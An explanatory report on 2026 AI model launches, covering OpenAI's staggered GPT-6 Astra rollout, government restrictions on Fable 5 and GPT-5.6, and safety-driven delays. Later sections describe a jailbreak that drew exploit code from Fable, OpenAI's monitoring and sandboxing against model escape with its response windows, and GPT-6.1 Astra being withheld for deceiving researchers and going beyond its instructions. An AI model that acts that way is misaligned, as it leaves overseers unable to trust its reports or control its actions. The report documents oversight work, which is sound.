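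The model itself may also differ slightly between products. OpenAI notes that the version of GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode was not quite the same as the one in the API, Codex and ChatGPT Work (the mode for longer projects). Benchmark scores measured through the API are therefore only an approximate guide to what people get in the app.

### Astra's first four days

On Thursday 3 September 2026, OpenAI opened Astra to a limited set of organisations. The first users came from Daybreak, its programme for vetted security work. OpenAI promised to release the model to all ChatGPT Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users, and through the API, Azure and Bedrock, "over the coming days". 9to5Mac noted that GPT-5.6 had also started with a restricted preview, which did not include ChatGPT.

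| Date in California | Who could use Astra |
|---|---|
| 3 September | Chosen organisations in Daybreak |
| 4 September, by early afternoon | Business customers and Pro subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month begin to get access |
| 4 September, by early evening | Altman announces access for all Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users, in ChatGPT Work and Codex |
| By 7 September | The API is open as well |

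The second row comes from Hall's *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which noted that subscribers on the $20 Plus plan had also been the last to get access in other recent launches. This time they were only hours behind. 凤凰网's *奥尔特曼致歉“GPT-6 Astra AI上线混乱* (2026), a Chinese news report, carried Altman's announcement for all the paying tiers on the morning of 5 September in China, when it was still the evening of the 4th in California. For the last row, Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* listed the API as open on 7 September, but it may have opened a day or two earlier.

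These dates mark when OpenAI opened each tier, but some people got access later. Astra was off by default in Enterprise workspaces, so employees couldn't use it until an administrator switched it on.

### The complaints and the apology

Subscribers filled the replies to OpenAI employees' launch posts with complaints. The Chinese journalist 鲍 writes in *GPT-6 Astra上线首日翻车* that Pro users were the angriest because they paid the most and were used to getting new models on the first day. Altman admitted that something had also gone wrong when the announcement went online. ChatGPT had an outage earlier that day, though nobody has connected it to the launch.

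Altman apologised within hours and called the rollout messy. He said he hoped people could use Astra over the weekend but couldn't promise it. OpenAI offered paying users one reset of their usage allowance for each day they went without Astra, counting from 4 September. Altman announced access for all paying users that same evening, so the offer probably came to one reset for most of them.

OpenAI had kept to its published plan, which said "coming days", by opening ChatGPT to paying users in about one day. But it had mismanaged their expectations by announcing the model with great fanfare and then serving its best-paying individual customers after a group that most of them could not join. Altman had made a similar admission about the 2025 launch of GPT-5, saying that OpenAI had badly mishandled parts of it.

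### A gap of a day or a month

Astra's API opened at most three days after the first ChatGPT subscribers got the model. For other releases, the gap has ranged from nothing to almost four weeks.

| Model | ChatGPT or Codex | API | Gap in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 18 December 2025 | 14 January 2026 | 27 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 24 February 2026 | 19 |
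| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 5 March 2026 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 24 April 2026 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 September 2026 | By 7 September 2026 | 3 at most |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 November 2026 | 17 November 2026 | 0 |

TestingCatalog reported the GPT-5.2 launch, and most of the other API dates come from OpenAI's changelog. The two longest gaps were for specialised coding models. OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex to paying Codex users and said it was working towards "safely enabling" API access in the coming weeks, although it had rated the model below High for cybersecurity. A lab can therefore hold back an API even when its safety framework doesn't require it.

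GPT-5.3-Codex was available in Codex for 19 days before developers could build it into their own software. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI delayed full API access because it would have allowed people to automate the model at scale. A program using the API can send requests continuously, and so make many more in a day than a person typing them.

The delay in GPT-5.5's API release is harder to explain this way. On launch day, OpenAI said that the API required different safeguards and that it was still working on them with partners and customers, but it opened the API the next day. OpenAI could not have designed and tested a new set of safeguards overnight, so it must have finished most of the work before launch. It may have used the extra day for final checks or to see how the model behaved in ChatGPT.

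Cloud resellers can lag much further behind. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 both reached Amazon Bedrock on 1 June, 38 and 88 days after their respective API launches. OpenAI's models first became available through that Bedrock service that day, so the delays had more to do with a new business arrangement than with either model. For Astra, OpenAI announced Azure and Bedrock together with its own API.

### GPT-6.2 and the reviews that came too early

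OpenAI took a simpler approach on 17 November, when it launched GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in ChatGPT Work, Codex and the API together. Customers on Plus, Pro, Enterprise and education plans all got the models at the same time. The only obvious difference between plans was speed. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that subscribers paying $200 a month could use the new Ultrafast service with Sol, while those paying $500 could use it with either model.

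GPT-6.2 Astra's price per task was less than a third of its predecessor's. If running costs fell by as much, the same computers could handle about three times as many tasks, which could explain why OpenAI was able to open everything at once. Another possible reason is that the safeguards for a model of this class had already been in use for more than two months. OpenAI gave neither reason, and it may just have wanted to avoid another apology.

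At this launch, some people with early access complained that the models got stuck in unproductive loops, gave up on tasks too soon and wrote confusing summaries. One spent days trying to improve a coding project, which ended up performing worse than before. Others praised Astra for finding problems that other models had missed. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI replied that the company had made substantial changes in the three or four days before launch, and that he thought some reviewers had missed them.

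That is plausible, because labs keep changing models until close to release, and outside safety testers have the same difficulty. But Sottiaux was defending his company's product, and he didn't show that the changes had fixed the faults people described. He also conceded that the models still needed work on creative taste and ease of use. The reviewers could settle the question by repeating the same tasks on the released version.

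A reviewer needs at least a few days to try a model on serious work. If the lab changes the model during those days, a review published on launch day will be partly out of date and may describe a version that nobody can use any more. The review could make the model look worse than it is, as OpenAI believes happened here, or better, if a late change introduces a fault. A careful reviewer would state which version they used and when, then check the main findings again after launch.

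Astra's launch in September had caused the opposite problem, since many reviewers couldn't test the model. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) wrote that he didn't have much to say about it because he hadn't tried it yet. Franzen (2026) acknowledged in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that journalists had a press briefing and, in some cases, the launch materials in advance. They could report OpenAI's benchmark scores and the testimonials it had chosen, but readers had to wait for independent reviews by ordinary users.

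### What other labs do

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in its Gemini app, its developer API and its cloud service on the same day, 18 November 2025. It held back Deep Think, a mode in which the model reasons for longer, to do more safety testing. Six days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in its apps, its API and three cloud services at once.

Fable 5 also opened to subscribers and developers on the same day, 9 June 2026, but Anthropic planned to end subscribers' included access after 22 June. That would have favoured developers, roughly the reverse of what OpenAI did with GPT-5.5.

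DeepSeek released V4 in its chat app and API on 24 April 2026, the day GPT-5.5 reached OpenAI's API. V4 came in a large version, Pro, and a smaller one, Flash, and a shortage of computing capacity limited the Pro service from the start. DeepSeek also published the weights, so other companies could offer Pro on their own computers, and delaying DeepSeek's API would have done little for safety.

In these examples, the app and the API most often opened together. When they didn't, OpenAI usually released the model in its own app or coding tool first, mostly with models that were unusually good at coding or hacking. The sample is small and mostly from OpenAI, so it is better evidence of that company's habits than of an industry rule.

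### Safety, capacity, revenue or publicity?

OpenAI's most frequently stated reason for a late API is safety. The differences between the products support this, because the API is easier to automate than the app and OpenAI knows less about who is using it. Safety explains the waits for the two Codex models well. It is a less convincing explanation for Astra, because almost everyone got the model within four days and its advanced hacking abilities stayed restricted in every product. OpenAI also can't have changed the safeguards much based on what it learned from the first organisations in a single day.

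OpenAI also gave capacity as a reason for Astra's limited start. In *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, Forlini (2026) reports a spokesperson saying that the limited start would let the company scale up its computing, because Astra was "a very large model". Anthropic gave a similar reason for Fable 5. Capacity explains why a lab would begin with a few organisations and add Plus, a much cheaper plan, after Pro and Business. It doesn't explain why OpenAI could serve all these customers a day after saying it needed time, unless the extra computers were about to come online anyway or the complaints made it hurry.

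Safety and capacity are also hard to separate, because closer monitoring of a model leaves less computing power for serving customers. OpenAI runs its monitor for unauthorised actions whenever outside customers use Astra with tools, "with significant compute cost".

Revenue may affect release timing, but this is an inference. Companies and Pro subscribers pay more than Plus subscribers, so a lab short of computing capacity has an obvious reason to serve them first. Delaying the API also gives the lab's own coding tool a few weeks without rivals built on the same model. OpenAI's Codex would have benefited from this in early 2026, when OpenAI held back the API for two coding models in a row. But a delay also costs the lab API sales, and OpenAI opened GPT-5.4 everywhere on the same day in March, even though it had the same incentive to protect Codex. Revenue seems more likely to have influenced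 the order in which subscribers got access than the length of the API delays.

The case for publicity as the reason rests mainly on Astra. OpenAI could have waited a day and announced the model when paying users could open it. By announcing it on 3 September, OpenAI got headlines two days after Anthropic released Fable 5.1, the rival model it compared Astra with in its benchmarks. There is no direct evidence that this decided the date. If publicity was the aim, it only partly succeeded, because one headline (Schoon, 2026) began "OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, 'the world's most intelligent and aligned model'" and ended "that you can't use just yet".

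## How far can a government delay or shape a launch?

In June 2026, OpenAI delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 by 13 days at the White House's request, and Anthropic took Fable 5 offline for 19 days to comply with a US export-control order. No federal law required either company to get permission before a launch.

Governments can influence a release in several ways, which differ mainly in whether the lab can refuse.

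| Instrument | Can the lab refuse? | What it can do to a date |
|---|---|---|
| Testing agreement | Yes | Nothing directly, though a bad result may persuade the lab to wait |
| Informal request | Yes, at some risk | Postpone general availability, by 13 days for GPT-5.6 |
| Binding order | Only by going to court | Block a release or take a released model offline, for 19 days with Fable 5 |
| Duty to publish or report | No | Make the lab finish its documents by about launch day |

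### Testing agreements and an early objection

US CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, made its first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. In May 2026 it added Google, Microsoft and xAI and updated the two older agreements, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). This was a change of direction for the Trump administration, which on its first day in office had rescinded a rule that made AI companies submit safety tests to the government.

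The agreements are voluntary, so officials can test a model but can't hold it back. UK AISI works on the same basis, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 although the institute had not been able to verify the final safeguards. A problem found in testing delays the launch only if the lab decides to fix it first.

That spring the White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access to Mythos Preview, a model the company had restricted because of its hacking ability. Hashim wrote in *Government control of AI has begun* that this might be the first time the government had to decide who gets access to dangerous AI capabilities. He wanted Congress to set rules before the next case. Any delay was fairly short, since Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations on 2 June, eight weeks after it announced the model.

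### The June executive order

On the same day, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. He had refused to sign an earlier version on 21 May, telling reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models* reports that cutting the review period from 90 days to 30 helped persuade him.

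The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets no numerical threshold for the models it covers. It directs agencies to create a classified process for measuring a model's advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are "covered frontier models". The order includes no other capability in this test, so a model dangerous only in biology would apparently not be covered. A lab that wants to know whether its model is covered has to ask the government.

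Under the White House's executive order, labs may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to open it to "other trusted partners". *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) and King & Spalding's *White House issues executive order on AI innovation and security* instead count the 30 days back from public release. Reuters follows the order's definition in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026).

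Under the order's wording, the government's 30 days end when trusted partners get the model rather than at public release, which could add weeks to a launch. If a lab gives the government the full 30 days and then runs a 13-day partner preview, as long as the one for GPT-5.6, the public gets the model 43 days after the government does. If the 30 days ended at public release, the preview would fit inside them.

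Thirty days is also a maximum, so a lab could offer three. The order doesn't direct a lab to wait until the agencies finish, or to act on what they find.

Under the order, nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. But that limit applies only to that section, so the government keeps the powers it has under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

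### The order that took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. That Friday, it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordering it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

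The order also applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details, but it understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak.

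Anthropic gave a fuller account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the exploit demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If that account is right, taking Fable offline removed only abilities that attackers could get elsewhere.

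This comparison comes from Anthropic. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risk. His testimony, as S&P Global (2026) reported it, included no technical findings to compare with Anthropic's. Kessler said that other departments had not formally reviewed the decision and that the rules did not require them to.

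Anthropic also argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to every lab would stop them all from releasing new models. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

#### The legal basis

The letter relied on two powers. One comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other comes from a regulation that lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence, if an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

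According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had never treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It also departed from the bureau's advice in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software through the cloud, without receiving its code, was not an export. Nobody had previously used the military-intelligence rule, which concerns particular countries, to require a licence for every foreigner worldwide.

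Congress was already considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to let the bureau regulate remote access. The law firm took this as a sign that legislators thought existing law didn't give the bureau that power. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Since the department withdrew its controls within weeks, a court may never have to decide whether they were lawful.

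#### The terms of return

On 26 June, Lutnick let certain trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July.

In the meantime, Anthropic added a new classifier, developed with the government, that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. That makes the recall harder to justify on technical grounds, since CAISI is part of the department that ordered it.

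The shutdown also used up most of the two weeks in which Anthropic had promised subscribers Fable at no extra charge. When the model came back, subscribers got another week, but they could use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable.

The settlement extends to later launches. Thomas and colleagues reported that Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols for future models and to report malicious activity, and that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to have its staff work alongside the government's testers.

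Some people suspected the order was meant to punish Anthropic. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, who couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness. The security researcher Peter Girnus thought Anthropic had brought it on itself by describing its product as a munition. The government's treatment of OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence that Anthropic wasn't the only target.

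### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month, and Sam Altman discussed it at the White House in early June. On 24 June he spoke to Lutnick, who wanted all the relevant parts of government to have tested and approved the model. The next day, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reported that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, had asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. According to Axios, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

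The preview began on Friday 26 June. About 20 organisations could use GPT-5.6 through the API and Codex, but not through ChatGPT. OpenAI had expected that it might need to stagger the release, but not that officials would approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*.

OpenAI described this part more mildly, saying it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) explain in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the company sent names and officials gave feedback. If OpenAI admitted nobody the officials objected to, they were in effect approving the partners.

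The administration's main reason was that GPT-5.6 had abilities similar to those of Mythos, a source told Axios. Officials wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate. The source called this the normal treatment for models that capable and denied that it was a turn towards heavier regulation. But the process for reviewing such models was still being designed, so OpenAI had no published standard to meet.

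OpenAI accepted the preview as the quickest route to a general release. But the company wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, developers, companies, cyber defenders and partners abroad.

CAISI did more testing while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official rejected that description in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

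Altman wrote on 26 June that OpenAI had been planning an open launch that day, so by the company's own plan, the request accounts for all 13 days. OpenAI scheduled two more weeks of human red teaming before the general release. There were weaknesses to work on, since UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, Altman later said that OpenAI had made "many changes" after talking to the administration, and he called the government's technical abilities impressive. Without a list of the changes, it is hard to judge how much the delay improved safety.

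#### Was it really voluntary?

OpenAI could legally have refused. But it had just seen Anthropic lose its two best models overnight, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this implicitly threatened every other lab. Kessler came close to confirming this in July, when he was asked how the government could make the next lab cooperate. He replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the executive order's process.

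There is also evidence that OpenAI would have cooperated even without the threat. It was already working with officials on the release before the order against Anthropic, and a lab that sells to the government has other reasons to stay on good terms with it. The threat probably affects how long a lab will accept restrictions more than whether it will talk to officials.

### The unpublished framework

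The executive order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary process. On 4 August the White House presented the process to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia but did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already reviewed a draft, according to a Politico report cited in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

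Public information about the US framework for reviewing models before release comes mainly from people familiar with the discussions. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and present a national security risk, but her source said it doesn't clearly define either condition. Labs can submit a model for up to 30 days before release. A group of officials from different parts of the administration carries out the review.

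The government reportedly wants to review models that are as close to launch-ready as possible. This keeps outside testers from studying a checkpoint that the lab later changes, but it makes the review more likely to delay a launch. A lab can keep developing a model while others test an early version, whereas major changes to a finished model would make the review out of date. GPT-5.5 came 49 days after GPT-5.4, so a 30-day review would have taken up about 60% of that interval. The 90 days in the earlier draft of the order would have exceeded it.

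The framework may also limit what the lab itself can do with the model during those 30 days. Nolan cites an Axios report that submitted models would stay in high-security environments, with detailed records of access and restrictions on employees. Labs use unreleased models for their own coding and research, so these limits could hurt them more than the lost sales.

#### Astra and the November launches

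Officials had worked with labs on several releases before the framework existed. Google, for example, said on 21 July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. Events since the framework was created are harder to trace. The White House had not published it by 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed basic matters that remained unclear, including which models the framework covers.

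Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) attributes Astra's delay to safety testing that OpenAI added on its own initiative, even though OpenAI said in August that it would work with the relevant government agencies to test the model, the first it rated Critical for cybersecurity. In the case of GPT-5.6, OpenAI openly blamed a government request.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT Work, Codex and the API on the same day in November, without an approved-customer preview like GPT-5.6's. The government may still have played a part, because a lab can complete a confidential review before it announces a model, and outsiders would then see an ordinary launch. If the framework works as intended, its effect on launch dates will be harder to detect than June's improvised restrictions were.

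### What the law requires at release

Europe, California and New York have passed laws on frontier models. They mostly govern what a lab must document and disclose.

The European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has used, or will use, more than 10²⁵ computing operations in training. The law presumes that a model above that level poses a systemic risk. Labs can show that they comply by following the EU's code of practice. Its signatories promise to release a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable, and to send the EU's AI Office a report on those risks by the time the model enters the European market. A lab acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days later if it sends an interim report on time.

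The lab doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to reply. The code's norm of 20 business days for outside testing could affect a schedule more than the report does. But since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act, including by asking a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are the nearest European equivalent to the order against Fable, but unlike that order, they are defined in a published law.

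California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it doesn't review models before release. A lab that already publishes a system card on launch day has done most of the work needed to comply.

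The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it along the lines of California's law. The rewritten act drops the ban and relies on disclosure and reports of safety incidents. It takes effect in January 2027.

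None of the three laws sets a fixed waiting period, so a developer that has finished its tests and paperwork can release its model on the day it chooses.

### Should governments have a formal gate?

Labs decide on their own launches, and they lose money and attention by waiting. An official with the power to hold a model could insist on a check the lab would rather skip. For example, the official could have held GPT-5.5 until UK AISI had verified its final safeguards. Governments may also know things about foreign hackers that labs don't.

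The Fable case shows how a government gate can go wrong. If Anthropic's tests are right, the government took a widely used product away from everyone because of a technique that worked on much weaker models. Such a mistake also hurts defenders, who lose the tool along with attackers.

Many critics object more to the way the government has acted than to the idea of restricting a dangerous model. When Trump signed the executive order, Ball predicted that it would become a system of compulsory approval, and in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* he counts Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote in a post quoted by Forlini that the country can't regulate its most important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". The administration can partly defend the secrecy, because publishing the questions in a test of hacking ability could help attackers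 measure and improve their own systems, but this doesn't explain why the deadlines, the list of reviewers or the way to challenge a decision should be secret.

Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, imagines a president giving one political party early access to a model before an election, or holding back a company's model while letting a competitor release its own because the president's family has invested in it. The think tank has no evidence that either has happened. It accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would put a civilian agency in charge.

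Such a law would address the complaints about secrecy and arbitrary decisions. It would not satisfy people who think the government should stay out of releases, such as Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who considers the framework more burdensome than anything the Biden administration did. Separately, smaller companies worry that customers may come to prefer models the government has reviewed. Stan (2026) says in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the administration largely left open-source developers out of its preview of the rules.

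Open-weight models are the hardest problem for any American attempt to control releases. The August framework appears to exclude them, even though the open models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are among those that worry Washington most. DeepSeek estimated in April that it was three to six months behind the leading labs, so a 30-day hold on each American flagship would use up between a sixth and a third of that lead. The hold would be worthwhile if defenders used the time to fix their software. But if it only kept the model from everyone, defenders included, it would shorten the lead without leaving anyone better prepared for a comparable open model.

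## When have safety concerns delayed or stopped a launch?

In August 2026 OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model was capable of severe cyberattacks. In September it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done badly on alignment tests. By the end of November Anthropic had also pushed back some launches while it improved its filters against misuse. When OpenAI postponed an open-weight model in July 2025, Altman gave less specific reasons, citing additional safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025).

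### How a finding becomes a delay

Under OpenAI's framework, a worrying test result delays a launch only if it places the model at a capability level whose required safeguards don't exist yet. The length of the delay therefore depends mostly on how long the missing safeguards take to build. GPT-5.5 reached the High level for cybersecurity without any announced delay, because OpenAI had already built many of that level's safeguards for earlier models.

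OpenAI can act before it is certain that a model has crossed a threshold. With Astra, it tightened its controls as soon as it could not rule out the Critical level. At that level, its framework also requires safeguards during development, so a missing safeguard can stop training and internal testing, which can delay the release.

Alignment tests can also stop a launch. The framework's three categories all concern dangerous capabilities, but a model no better at hacking than its predecessor could still be unfit for release because it deceives people or exceeds its instructions. There is no published pass mark for alignment, so decisions based on it are harder for outsiders to predict or check.

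### Astra, from 7 August to 3 September

On the evening of 6 August, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that Astra might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model meets the threshold if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also meets the threshold if it can devise a new kind of attack on well-defended targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

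OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. A White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI still intended to release the model eventually, and suggested this might be the first public case of a lab slowing a model specifically because of cyber risk. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos Preview from the public over cyber risk in April, so the claim is best read as referring to slowed development.

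On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The pause followed the Hugging Face incident and covered some of Astra's training. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold, as were many tests and training jobs that staff had not yet moved to more secure systems.

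OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, it explained that the held runs were for future versions of Astra, not the one about to launch. In the same post, it confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold, based partly on the working attacks the model had built in staff trials. It also judged the safeguards sufficient for release. Astra launched on 3 September, 27 days after the first public warning.

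The full delay was probably longer than the time OpenAI spent on extra safety work during those 27 days, because some of the delay began earlier. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the release had been "delayed a certain number of weeks", first because everything stopped after the Hugging Face incident and then because OpenAI took extra time to make the launch safe. People outside the company cannot calculate the delay in days without knowing the launch date OpenAI originally intended.

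OpenAI also gave the incident different weight in different explanations. On 18 August it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026), although it said the incident had underscored the urgency. Two weeks later the spokesperson named the incident first. Both accounts can be true, since OpenAI was responding to both a security failure and a threshold. But the difference affects how much credit the framework deserves. The framework gave OpenAI a reason to hold Astra back on 7 August, whereas some of the earlier delay came from repairing weaknesses that a breach had exposed.

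### What OpenAI added, and what it cost

Before the incident, OpenAI's monitoring focused on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement-learning runs. It did not cover some other training and testing in which models used tools, and the company did not learn of the Hugging Face breach until a week after it happened. OpenAI has since tested the safeguards its public products had at the time and believes they would have prevented the incident. If that is right, its models had weaker safeguards inside the company than in its public products, and postponing a launch would not have fixed the problem.

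The new monitoring system uses detectors that read the model's internal activity at every token it generates. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and its full sequence of actions. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system finding something concerning. If a critical security boundary seems to have been crossed, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On that schedule, a dangerous run could continue for about an hour after the system first detected it.

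OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running it, though the figure varies a lot between tasks. If the total supply of computing power is fixed, the lab therefore gets about 83% as much work from the model as it would without monitoring. OpenAI still needs this extra computing power after launch, because it also monitors customers whenever they use Astra with tools.

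OpenAI now runs untrusted code in stronger sandboxes and isolates risky work from the internet, so that one compromised service should not be enough for a model to escape. It also encrypts Astra's checkpoints. For customer use, it trained the model to refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it considers high-risk, and extended its monitoring of those accounts to connect evidence from separate conversations. OpenAI wrote that securing its research systems had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total in money or time.

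### The withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, 25 days after Astra's launch, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. The Wall Street Journal first reported the story.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, attributed the decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra to weak results on alignment tests. Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the model was readier to deceive than earlier ones and more likely to go beyond its instructions to finish a task. Gangwar (2026) adds in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that it tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. The model was also supposed to be much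 better at working without human help, which makes both faults more serious because a person who leaves a model alone for hours has to rely on its report of what it did.

Altman had given some warning in August, when he told the newsletter writer Alex Heath that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*.

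#### Was it postponed or abandoned?

News reports disagreed on whether OpenAI had delayed or cancelled the release of its latest model over security concerns. The Associated Press called it a delay in its headline, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). In *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, Hale (2026) also expected the model to come out late, but Ray and Gangwar described a cancellation.

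OpenAI abandoned that version of the model, but Jackson reports that the company planned to keep using GPT-6.1 Astra's base model for later versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the safety failings. A base model is the product of pretraining, the first long stage of training, and a lab can build several finished models from one base.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, 50 days after the announcement. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) names GPT-6 Astra as the new model's predecessor, so GPT-6.1 Astra had dropped out of the sequence. Judging by the timing and OpenAI's stated plan, the new model is probably one of the later versions the company had in mind. If it replaced the cancelled model, the reports of a delay were partly right, because customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer for a better Astra than they would have under the October plan.

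The decision applied only to GPT-6.1 Astra. On 26 October OpenAI published safety results for another 6.1 model, GPT-6.1 Terra, in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The addendum includes tests for deception and for respecting restrictions, the two areas in which GPT-6.1 Astra had reportedly failed.

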